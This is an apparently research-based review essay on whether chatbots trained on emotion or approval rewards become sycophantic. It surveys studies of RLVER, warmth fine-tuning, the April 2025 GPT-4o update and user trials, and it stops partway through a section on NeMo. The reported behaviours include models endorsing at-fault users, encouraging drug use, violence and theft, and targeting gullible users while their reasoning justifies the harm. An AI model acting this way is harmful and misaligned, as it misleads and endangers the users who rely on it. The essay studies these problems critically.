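Anderson and colleagues suggest a different kind of matching, in which users choose whether they want an assistant that carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them. They note that people complain both when a chatbot is too affirming and when it is too cold, so one default manner won't suit everyone. Users who choose to be challenged also give the chatbot permission to say unwelcome things later, even when they would prefer reassurance. A SAGE character's hidden intention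 gives the chatbot no such permission, and because the character's intention and reaction rules are fixed, it is unlikely to later accept a challenge it didn't want.

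## Do models trained to comfort or please become more sycophantic?

Models don't always learn the behaviour their rewards favour, so the argument that a mood reward favours agreement needs to be tested on trained models. Zhang, Xie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because the Reddit posts they used come with a verdict on who was at fault. Other researchers have trained models on signals that resemble a mood reward to varying degrees, from simulated users' approval to example replies in a warm tone.

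### Released chatbots trained for empathy

Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that endorsement increased in three of RLVER's released models. They ran the same test on three other released chatbots that had learned empathy through reinforcement learning, and endorsement increased in some of those too. The biggest change was in Kardia-R1, which endorsed 64% of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty, compared with 30% for the model it was built from. MINT-1.7B also endorsed more of them than its original model did. MINT-4B showed no increase according to one language-model judge and an increase of under 3 points according to the other.

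Five of the six usable models became clearly more willing to tell people in the wrong that they had done nothing wrong. (A seventh, RLVER's GRPO model with thinking, was unusable because about a fifth of its replies broke off.) This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had predicted in writing before the test that both RLVER's GRPO model and MINT-4B would show the increase, and only the first did. Each chatbot also differs from its original in training data and algorithm as well as reward, so the reward may not have caused the increase.

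Their controlled experiment, in which only the share of validation-seeking users changed, is better evidence that the reward is responsible. It also shows what kind of change takes place. A model might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it has become readier to endorse everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters that the model endorses, F the share of at-fault posters that it endorses, and z the function that converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Then:

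discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model distinguishes more between posters who were at fault and those who weren't, and a lower c means it endorses posters more readily. The original Qwen model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seeking users in training from zero to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12, which corresponds to endorsing roughly 79% of not-at-fault posters and 50% of at-fault ones.

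The trained model can still distinguish posters the forum blamed from those it didn't about as well as before, but it says "You did nothing wrong" more often to both groups. One defense is that, on the test's even mix of posters, the model's endorsements match the forum's verdict about 64% of the time both before and after training. The extra reassurance for people who deserved it offsets the extra for people who didn't.

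The increase in reassurance is sycophantic because it comes from what pleases users, not from better evidence about who was at fault. False reassurance is also harder to correct than missing reassurance, because someone who is wrongly told that a quarrel wasn't their fault has little reason to ask anyone else, while someone who didn't get the reassurance they deserved can ask a friend.

Asking for honesty does little to reduce sycophancy. Across the models trained with validation-seeking users, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 13 points when the post included no request for honesty and by 11 points when the poster asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong. Even before training, the request lowered endorsement by less than 4 points.

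The measure seems to separate agreement from emotional validation. Two annotators who didn't know the study's hypothesis labelled 150 replies. Where they agreed, the language-model judges matched them at least 96% of the time. One annotator judged that 52 of the replies were warm but also pointed out the poster's fault, and the language-model judges counted only 7 of those as endorsements.

Standard tests did not detect the change. The validation score in ELEPHANT, a set of measures of social sycophancy, did not rise for the trained models. That score counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also tells the poster what they did wrong. On SycophancyEval, which tests, among other things, whether a model abandons its answer when the user doubts it, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the original. Yet the same models endorsed at-fault posters 6 to 25 points more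 often. A developer who trains a chatbot on a mood reward and runs the usual tests could therefore miss this increase.

### Users who press for validation

Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested single replies, but a user in distress may keep pushing. Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, built the Adversarial Empathy Benchmark to test how RLVER models respond to this pressure. It has six kinds of difficult conversation, in which the user does things such as gaslight the chatbot, escalate, or press for unconditional validation. They ran 480 conversations under eight conditions, using two RLVER models and two untuned Qwen models, each with and without thinking.

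RLVER's PPO model with thinking got a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untuned model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it was 47% better at detecting users' hidden intentions.

This may not show resistance to pressure, because the final score reflects how much the chatbot improves the user's emotional state, which is close to what RLVER was rewarded for in training. If a user insists on hearing that the birthday quarrel was entirely the friend's fault, a chatbot could get a high score either by calming the user down without giving in or by giving in at once.

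The benchmark's scoring penalizes formulaic replies, so repeating "Your feelings are valid" shouldn't score well. But "She turned up late to your birthday and then walked out on you. None of this is your fault" isn't formulaic, because it uses the details of the evening, and it still simply takes the user's side. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that this audit of RLVER doesn't examine whether the model endorses users who are at fault, so it can't show whether the model holds firm or is just good at pleasing people.

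The untuned model's score is also strange, because a Qwen model of that size scored 13.3 out of 100 with SAGE's standard users but 0.761 with users designed to be hostile. The scenarios differ and the simulator may too, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But if both reflect the user's final emotion, the hostile users were surprisingly easy to cheer up.

Deeraj S K and colleagues also measured how well each model tracked the user's emotional state, separately from how well it improved that state. RLVER's best model was not significantly better at tracking than the untuned model with thinking (p = 0.650, so a difference this size could easily be chance). A model that had learned what generally pleases people, without following how this particular person felt, would produce this pattern. So would one that followed the user's feelings but didn't show it in its text. With only about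 60 conversations per condition, the study could also have missed a modest improvement. Deeraj S K and colleagues say the gap is evidence about behaviour within one family of simulators, not about the model's inner understanding.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams and Carroll trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which resemble RLVER's emotion score but are cruder and come without written reasoning.

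In their therapy setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and the chatbot writes one reply. In the first version of the experiment, every user approved of replies that supported what they wanted to do. The original model had been through safety training and almost never encouraged such things. Within a few rounds of training on the feedback, it encouraged violence, substance abuse and theft, and even gave advice on how to go about them.

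Williams and Carroll considered this version unrealistic for therapy, because many people would think better of a therapist who told them a hard truth. Their finding that a model can single out a vulnerable 2% of users comes from a second version, in which the other users were immune to harmful encouragement. Those users' honest feedback protected them but not the vulnerable 2%. The model identified the vulnerable users from background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

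This seems to contradict the finding that RLVER-style training makes a model more likely to endorse everyone. The difference is probably due to what information the policy receives, since the models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained also targeted users once the goals were stated. A real emotional-support chatbot might start by endorsing everyone and move towards targeting users, because people reveal a lot about themselves over a long conversation, and a memory feature would carry that information into the next conversation.

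When Williams and Carroll had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Caring language in a model's reasoning, including that of RLVER's thinking models, is therefore poor evidence that the reply is good for anyone. Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests barely detected the change in this study either. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful replies.

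The size of the harm doesn't carry over to mood rewards. Williams and Carroll designed their simulated users to be vulnerable, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. RLVER's validation-seeking users want to hear that a quarrel wasn't their fault, a much milder request than encouragement to take drugs. The therapy conversations also lasted only one reply. Williams and Carroll tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable for harmful behaviour to increase much further.

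### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval from real users contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed chatbot. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

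The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

How OpenAI missed the problem is at least as relevant to mood rewards as what caused it. The model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company gave more weight to the users' opinion. RLVER's main evaluation has the same weakness because it relies on the same simulated user as its training.

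The episode is limited evidence about rewards, though. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and published no experiment that separated their effects. A thumbs up is also not a report of feeling better. It would be surprising if a reward based on positive emotion favoured fuelling someone's anger, but less so if the score really measures satisfaction with the chatbot, since angry people often like others to share their anger.

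RLVER is worse than OpenAI's training in one respect, because the emotion score is the only reward for what the chatbot says to the user. At OpenAI, user approval was one of several rewards, and others still covered things such as correctness and safety.

Earlier experiments had linked this kind of training to some forms of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a language model during reinforcement learning that used a preference model, which predicts the replies people would choose, to reward it. As training went on, the language model slanted its feedback on a text more towards the user's opinion of it, and its answers more towards the user's beliefs, but it did not become clearly more or less likely to repeat users' mistakes.

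### Rewarding empathy without a user's reaction

A developer could try to avoid the problem by rewarding empathetic replies regardless of how the user reacts. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which RLVER also started from. Another language model rated whether each reply showed understanding of the user, was warm and addressed the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these ratings with a smaller component for general quality and a penalty for very long output.

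On a test of counselling replies, the model improved from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score for honesty under pressure, which reflects whether it contradicts its own beliefs when prompted to, fell from 26% to 20%, a difference of seven or eight questions out of 125. Factual recall fell from 35% to 29%. These losses are modest and come from a single training run.

Sycophancy hardly changed, but the original model was already so sycophantic that the test left little room for an increase. It avoided siding with the user only 3.6% of the time, and the trained model 3.1%. The result therefore doesn't show whether empathy rewards increase sycophancy. The evidence from MINT-4B, whose reward also came from a third party's view of its empathy, is similarly inconclusive.

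### Warm examples and no reward at all

The most widely discussed evidence comes from fine-tuning without a reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The rewriting instructions, printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), required GPT-4o to keep every factual detail while reassuring users and validating their feelings. The models were therefore supposed to learn to validate users' feelings without learning to agree with them more.

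The warm models still learned to agree with users somewhat more. Ibrahim and colleagues asked both the warm models and the originals questions with known answers, on subjects including medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average. When the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the gap was 11 points. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. In the paper's opening example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and tells them they're right.

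The gap in error rates between the warm models and the original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points when users said they were sad, which matters for emotional support. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Emotion affected sycophancy less than some summaries of the study suggest. When the question contained a false belief, adding an emotional statement widened the gap only from 11 to 12.1 points.

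To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Telling a model to be warm had an effect similar to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to be kind, so a model that learns warm language from human text may also learn to avoid contradiction. Word order could also contribute, because a language model generates each word based on the ones before it, and a flat contradiction is a less natural continuation after "I'm so sorry you're going through this".

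Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth causes the loss of accuracy. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, including a version with ChatGPT's original replies. The models trained on the original replies generally lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama's score fell from 74% to 65% with either version. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from the mismatch between chatty training conversations and short factual questions.

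This objection is strong on accuracy but weaker on sycophancy, because Shi and colleagues used the same sycophancy test as in their reinforcement learning experiment, and none of the models trained on these conversations avoided the sycophantic answer more than about 5% of the time. Both studies may also be right. Shi and colleagues' models all have about 8 billion parameters, while the cold models that kept their accuracy were much larger. Fine-tuning might damage small models whatever the tone, and larger ones mainly when the tone is warm. RLVER's model is also small, with 7 billion parameters, though its mathematics and coding scores held up well.

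The warmth studies suggest that rewarding improvements in mood could make a chatbot more agreeable even if agreement itself was never rewarded, because warm language tends to come with agreement. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found evidence against this, at least for judgments about who was at fault. When none of the simulated users wanted validation, training on the emotion score did not change the Qwen model's endorsement rate.

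However, the trained models' validation scores on ELEPHANT didn't rise, so the models may not have become much warmer. If they didn't, the experiment is a poor test of warmth. Endorsement also rose by 6 points in one run that repeated the training on a Llama model without validation-seeking users. Users who want validation are clearly one cause of the problem, but warmth could be another, perhaps smaller, cause.

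### Warm replies to disagreeable users

If warmth and compliance come together because they occur together in the training data, different data might separate them. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on harmful requests. They fine-tuned four small models on conversations in which the user is sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure, and compared them with models trained on ordinary empathetic conversations. One of the comparison datasets was ESConv, and another was EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of short chats about emotional situations. The table shows how often each model went along with a harmful request:

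| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| ESConv | 55% | 44% | 41% | 85% |
| Disagreeable users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

Empathetic data did not always make a model more compliant, and ESConv made two of the four models less compliant. But only the conversations with disagreeable users reduced compliance in all four. The Llama figure somewhat overstates the method's effect, because Cheung and Yang had used that model and that test to choose disagreeableness over nine other personality traits.

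A second experiment compared models trained on several rewrites of the same conversations. Making only the users disagreeable improved safety, but the models lost the warmth they were being trained to show. Also rewriting the chatbot's replies, so that it stayed warm and defused tension, kept the safety gains and made all four models warmer than the originals. The same approach beat ordinary warmth training on mental-health conversations.

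This is encouraging for mood rewards, because it suggests that a model can be warm without being compliant and that the users in the training data affect the result. Zhang, Xie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about simulated users. But Cheung and Yang measured whether models help with harmful requests, not whether they agree with a user's account of a quarrel. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to hurt someone and still tell every user that their friend was to blame. In Cheung and Yang's example of a warm refusal, a user asks for the best way to torture someone, and the model avoids the harm without challenging the user, by apologizing and saying it isn't quite sure what the user means.

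## Does feeling better after a conversation show that it helped?

A mood reward uses felt relief, meaning how much better someone feels during or just after a conversation, as a sign that the conversation helped. But someone can feel better after a conversation and be no better off a week later, or be worse off because they've lost a friend they could have kept. Much of the worry about agreeable chatbots comes from this possibility.

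*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reviews the research and finds little support for the common belief that talking about an upsetting event gets it out of a person's system. In one study, events that people had talked about still affected them as much as events they had kept secret. In others, people who talked to an experimenter about an emotional event recovered no better than people who talked about something else, yet they rated the conversation as more beneficial. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) notes that talking about a bad experience also stirs up the emotions again, and that people do it anyway.

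### Comfort and reframing

Nils and Rimé tested whether the listener's response matters. They showed 89 people, mostly students' friends, a short film with testimony from two girls forced into prostitution as children, scenes of cruelty at livestock markets, and footage from Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked about the film for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling whom the researchers had secretly coached.

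Some of these listeners offered comfort, by showing empathy and sympathy. Others offered reframing, a more hopeful way of seeing the film. They pointed out that such footage had helped to tighten laws and close the markets, and that people are also capable of wonderful things. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Two days later, 81 of the participants came back, watched the film again and answered the same questions:

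| Listener's response | Upset after the talk (1–10) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Perceived benefit of the talk (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 4.47 |
| Comfort and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 4.62 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 4.23 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 3.70 |

Reframing left people less upset both straight after the talk and two days later. Comfort left them slightly more upset straight after the talk and made no clear difference two days later. Yet people who had received comfort tended to rate the talk as more beneficial, on questions such as whether it had made them feel better and reduced their negative feelings, though this difference was only a trend (p < 0.10). Comfort also made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely at first, but these effects had gone two days later.

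Reframing left people less upset than comfort did immediately after the conversation, but people judged the conversation itself more favorably when they were comforted. This doesn't quite fit the usual worry that comfort feels good now and reframing helps later. An accurate measure of distress might therefore have rewarded the reframing listeners, while a measure of satisfaction would have rewarded the comforting ones. SAGE's emotion score is closer to a measure of satisfaction.

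An earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues (2004), which Nils and Rimé also describe, supports the same conclusion. People watched an upsetting film and then talked to a listener who challenged their view of it, talked to one who validated it, talked alone, or didn't talk. Only those whose listener challenged their view recovered better than those who didn't talk.

But we can't learn much from either experiment about challenging someone's account of a quarrel. Nils and Rimé's listeners brought good news about the subjects of the film, which is a reason to feel less upset. Learning that the friend had come straight from a twelve-hour shift might have a similar effect in the birthday quarrel, but hearing that the sharp remark was cruel probably wouldn't. Their experiment also didn't test agreement, because the listeners who only offered comfort were told not to give opinions. This puts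 comfort at a slight disadvantage in the comparison, since the reframing-only listeners had a definite point of view to offer.

### Dwelling on problems together

Psychologists call it co-rumination when friends repeatedly discuss their problems and dwell on the bad feelings. A 2007 study by Rose, Carlson and Waller followed 813 schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends, but their symptoms of depression and anxiety also increased. Among boys, co-rumination predicted only closer friendships.

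The study wasn't an experiment, and the girls' symptoms also predicted more co-rumination later, so each probably contributes to the other. But it shows how someone can sincerely value a conversation that is part of a harmful pattern. A chatbot could make the pattern easier to fall into because it is available all night and will keep discussing the same subject.

The case for validation is stronger than these results might suggest, because reframing can backfire. Marigold and colleagues found in 2014 that people with low self-esteem were less receptive than others to support that put a positive spin on their problems, but just as receptive to support that validated their negative feelings. In laboratory conversations between friends, people who tried to reframe the problems of a friend with low self-esteem also thought the conversation had gone worse.

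Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may be best at first and reframing later, because people are rarely ready to change their view of an event just after it happens. They didn't test this. In their study, listeners reframed the film within minutes and it worked, but watching a film is very different from going through a divorce.

Their results also suggest that a listener can offer both comfort and reframing. People who received both rated the talk highest on average, and they were less upset two days later than people who received only comfort. "No wonder you're upset" followed by a useful question may therefore be a better reply than either part alone.

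### Sycophantic advice about real conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the three best-known experiments on AI that agrees with its users, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a conflict from their own past.

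An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the instructions for the live chatbot. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences below are the sycophantic condition minus the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

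| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions, about apologizing, doing something to make things better, and changing oneself. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those in the critical condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

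People nonetheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated them about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source more. In the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure trust, quality, conviction, repair and future use, but they didn't measure participants' mood. Many of the people who liked the chatbot and felt vindicated were probably also in a better mood, but the experiments show only that people like agreement, not that it relieves distress.

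The study also compared two extremes. The critical chatbot condemned users whether or not they deserved it, so some of the gap may come from its criticism making people feel guiltier. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, and reluctance to apologize was reasonable for any user who had done nothing wrong.

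The first experiment helps separate validation from agreement. Half the replies had a warm, informal tone and half had a neutral, machine-like one, but tone made no clear difference to how convinced participants were that they were right or how willing they were to make amends. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The problem therefore seems to come from what a reply endorses and leaves out, and both sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies can have a kind tone.

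### Can people tell when a chatbot is just agreeing?

Sycophancy can be hard to spot, so people may not discount the good feeling it gives them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, believing that the adviser was objective also made sycophancy more influential.

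Yu and Rau's results are more encouraging. Their participants rated the replies on six statements, including "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear." The scores rose with each step up the five levels of validation, especially sharply between mild support and openly taking the user's side, where trust also fell.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with outright criticism, which was also unpopular with Yu and Rau's participants. Cheng and colleagues' participants weren't offered a mildly supportive reply, which they might have preferred to either. Flattery is also easier to notice when it is meant for someone else, as it was in Yu and Rau's study.

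Yu and Rau also had ten recent models respond to 20 real conflicts, and used language models to score the replies on the same six statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, while GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8 each averaged above 4.3 out of 7. Personal conflicts drew more sycophantic replies than conflicts at work, so people may get the most agreement about conflicts that also affect a friend or partner.

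### Weeks of conversations

Single conversations can't show whether relief lasts. The closest test so far is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In its main experiment, 1,364 Americans either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o four times a week for three weeks or were in a comparison group without a chatbot. The chatbot users discussed questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval is most likely to do harm.

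People who talked to the sycophantic version felt better afterwards than people who talked to either of the others. They also felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. A mood reward based on their answers would have favoured the sycophantic version throughout the three weeks.

The later results were much less impressive:

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot |
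|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference |
| Time spent with others | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction with social interactions (1–7) | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 |

The drop in social satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the measure was exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that friends may seem less satisfying by comparison once a chatbot makes you feel almost as understood with no effort on your part. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. The researchers' statistical analysis fits this explanation, though that kind of analysis can't prove what caused the drop.

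These findings only partly support the idea that honesty has later benefits. Neither twelve sycophantic conversations nor twelve challenging ones improved people's emotional wellbeing, and the two groups didn't differ from each other. If challenge has a later benefit, it may show up in what people decide or how they treat others, or it may take longer than three weeks to appear.

Ibrahim and colleagues also weaken one part of the case against sycophancy. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured something slightly different, but this result suggests that some of the large effects they found were due to their critical chatbot.

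People still tend to choose the sycophantic version. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. It is reasonable to choose a chatbot because it is easy to talk to, but that choice is little evidence of whether its advice is good.

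Other trials have also found more change in the moment than later. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people reported higher wellbeing after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. The paper attributes this partly to people gradually taking on the chatbot's positive tone. The improvement is a real benefit and may sometimes be all a person needs, but the study leaves open whether it lasts.

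In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Afterwards, 75% of these people said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The advice had no significant long-term effect on wellbeing compared with casual conversation.

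The trial didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, so it can't show whether more honest advice would have worked better. It does show that neither liking advice nor following it is evidence of benefit. People are still somewhat critical of the advice they get, however. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from AI when it was badly justified.

Some trials have looked at loneliness and dependence, including one run by OpenAI and MIT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out that trial's questions, such as whether personal conversations or a more engaging voice affect how lonely people feel and how much they socialize. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the results for 981 people over four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended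 to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't control how much people used it, so the reason may be that lonely people chat more.

Ibrahim and colleagues say their finding on emotional wellbeing is consistent with the results of the OpenAI and MIT trial, Luettgau and colleagues, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). None of these trials directly tested a mood reward, since none compared a chatbot before and after training on one. Most participants were members of the general public, who may have had little distress to recover from.

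### What users say about validation

People in distress have posted online about their experiences with chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Opinion was clearly divided: about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 9% raised serious concerns. These figures are rough because they are based on word lists, and people who post about ChatGPT aren't typical users.

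Those who valued validation included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them get through a crisis or recognize that a relationship was abusive, and a few said it had saved their lives. It would be wrong to dismiss these accounts because the chatbot was agreeable. Someone who has spent years hearing that everything is their fault may badly need to hear that it isn't, and in an abusive relationship that reassurance may well be accurate.

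Other users described harm from the same behaviour. One, who had health anxiety, said that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request, which made their anxiety worse. Another had been sure that a project would succeed, then lost all motivation after realizing that ChatGPT's praise had been flattery. Several worried that constant approval encourages people to cut off friends who are trying to help. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, and that chatbots should adapt to the situation.

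That conclusion is reasonable if it means offering more emotional validation to someone in crisis, but riskier if it means agreeing with them more. People who are isolated or in crisis have fewer people to correct a chatbot's mistake, so a false "You did nothing wrong" could harm them more than it would harm someone with a sensible relative to talk to.

### When is relief a fair sign of help?

Anderson and colleagues describe sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, because a model trained this way learns to treat endorsing people's views as the same thing as supporting them. They define wellbeing as how well a person's life goes over time, and point out that it can be better or worse than the person's feelings at a given moment suggest. For example, an athlete may be glad of a workout that hurts, and a smoker may wish they didn't enjoy cigarettes. People also get used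 to small boosts in mood, so repeating them may not produce a lasting improvement.

They cite Luettgau and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues as evidence about people. These studies support the claim that pleasing advice can fail to improve wellbeing and can make people less willing to repair a relationship. The studies don't show that pleasing advice usually makes people less happy in the long run, and the three-week trial found no sign of that.

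Sometimes, though, relief is most of what a conversation can offer. Someone lying awake the night before a biopsy result can't do anything until the clinic opens. If talking to a chatbot calms them enough to sleep, it has helped, and it doesn't matter much whether they feel any different in two weeks. The same is true for someone upset about a bad day at work that they'll forget within the week.

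Relief is a much weaker sign when the person still has something to decide or find out, particularly if someone else is affected. The user in the birthday quarrel has to decide whether to ring the friend. Feeling better might make that call easier or make it seem unnecessary. Ibrahim and colleagues found a hint of the second effect. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people felt less need to keep discussing their situation than people who had talked to the neutral one. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand.

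What the relief depends on also matters. A user who feels better because the chatbot recognized how much the dinner meant to them can keep that comfort whatever they learn later. But if the relief comes from the chatbot calling the friend selfish, it may last only until the user hears about the twelve-hour shift. In either case, the user could report the same improvement at the end of the conversation, and a mood reward would score the two replies equally.

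## Can the reward be changed so that honest challenge pays?

Several research teams have replaced the single mood score with a more detailed reward. Some include the user's understanding as well as their feelings, and some count a reply's effects a few messages later. Both changes could earn a well-timed challenge a higher reward than it gets under RLVER, which uses only the final emotion score. But most of these methods still score a reply against the user's own version of events, so a false "You did nothing wrong" can score as well as a true one.

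### NeMo: separate scores for feelings and understanding

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, from November 2026, presents a simulated user called MindFlow and a training method called NeMo. The researchers took 500 characters for training and 100 for testing from SAGE, and gave each two mental states instead of a single emotion score.

The emotional state consists of two numbers. Valence runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and arousal runs from 0 (flat) to 1 (highly agitated). The cognitive state is a written description of how the character explains the problem, including who or what caused it, and what they plan to do.

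Arousal determines how ready the character is for guidance. The researchers assume that people take in little when they are very agitated or very flat, and most when they are somewhere in between. Each character has a personal curve that peaks at arousal a and gets narrower as a second setting, d, increases. If x is the current arousal, the weight on cognitive support works out as:

w_cog = (x/a)^(a·d) × ((1 − x)/(1 − a))^((1 − a)·d)

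The weight on emotional support is 1 − w_cog. Suppose the curve for the user in the birthday quarrel peaks at an arousal of 0.5, with d set to 4. Just after the dinner, when the user's arousal is 0.9, the weight is 0.13 on guidance and 0.87 on emotional support. The weight on guidance rises to 0.41 at an arousal of 0.8 and to 1 at 0.5.

In one published conversation, the user is worried about someone who has stopped going to school and now won't leave home. Over six turns, the weight on guidance rises from 0.20 to 0.76, and NeMo moves from sympathy to advice on how to start a conversation. The weight can rise without much improvement in the user's mood. Between the second and third turns, it rises from 0.29 to 0.39 as arousal falls from 0.55 to 0.50, although valence barely improves (from −0.86 to −0.81).

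This is a sensible way to time a challenge. Nils and Rimé suggested that comfort may work best at first and reframing later, but didn't test the idea. MindFlow doesn't test it either, because its simulated users behave this way by design.

After each reply, a language model first checks whether the reply fits the character's current need, which may be empathy, a solution or a mixture. If the need is empathy, a reply counts as a mismatch unless it mainly offers empathy. The model then works out how the character's view, plans, valence and arousal change. Finally, it compares the character before and after the reply and gives each of the two states a change score between −10 and 10.

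### How NeMo looks ahead

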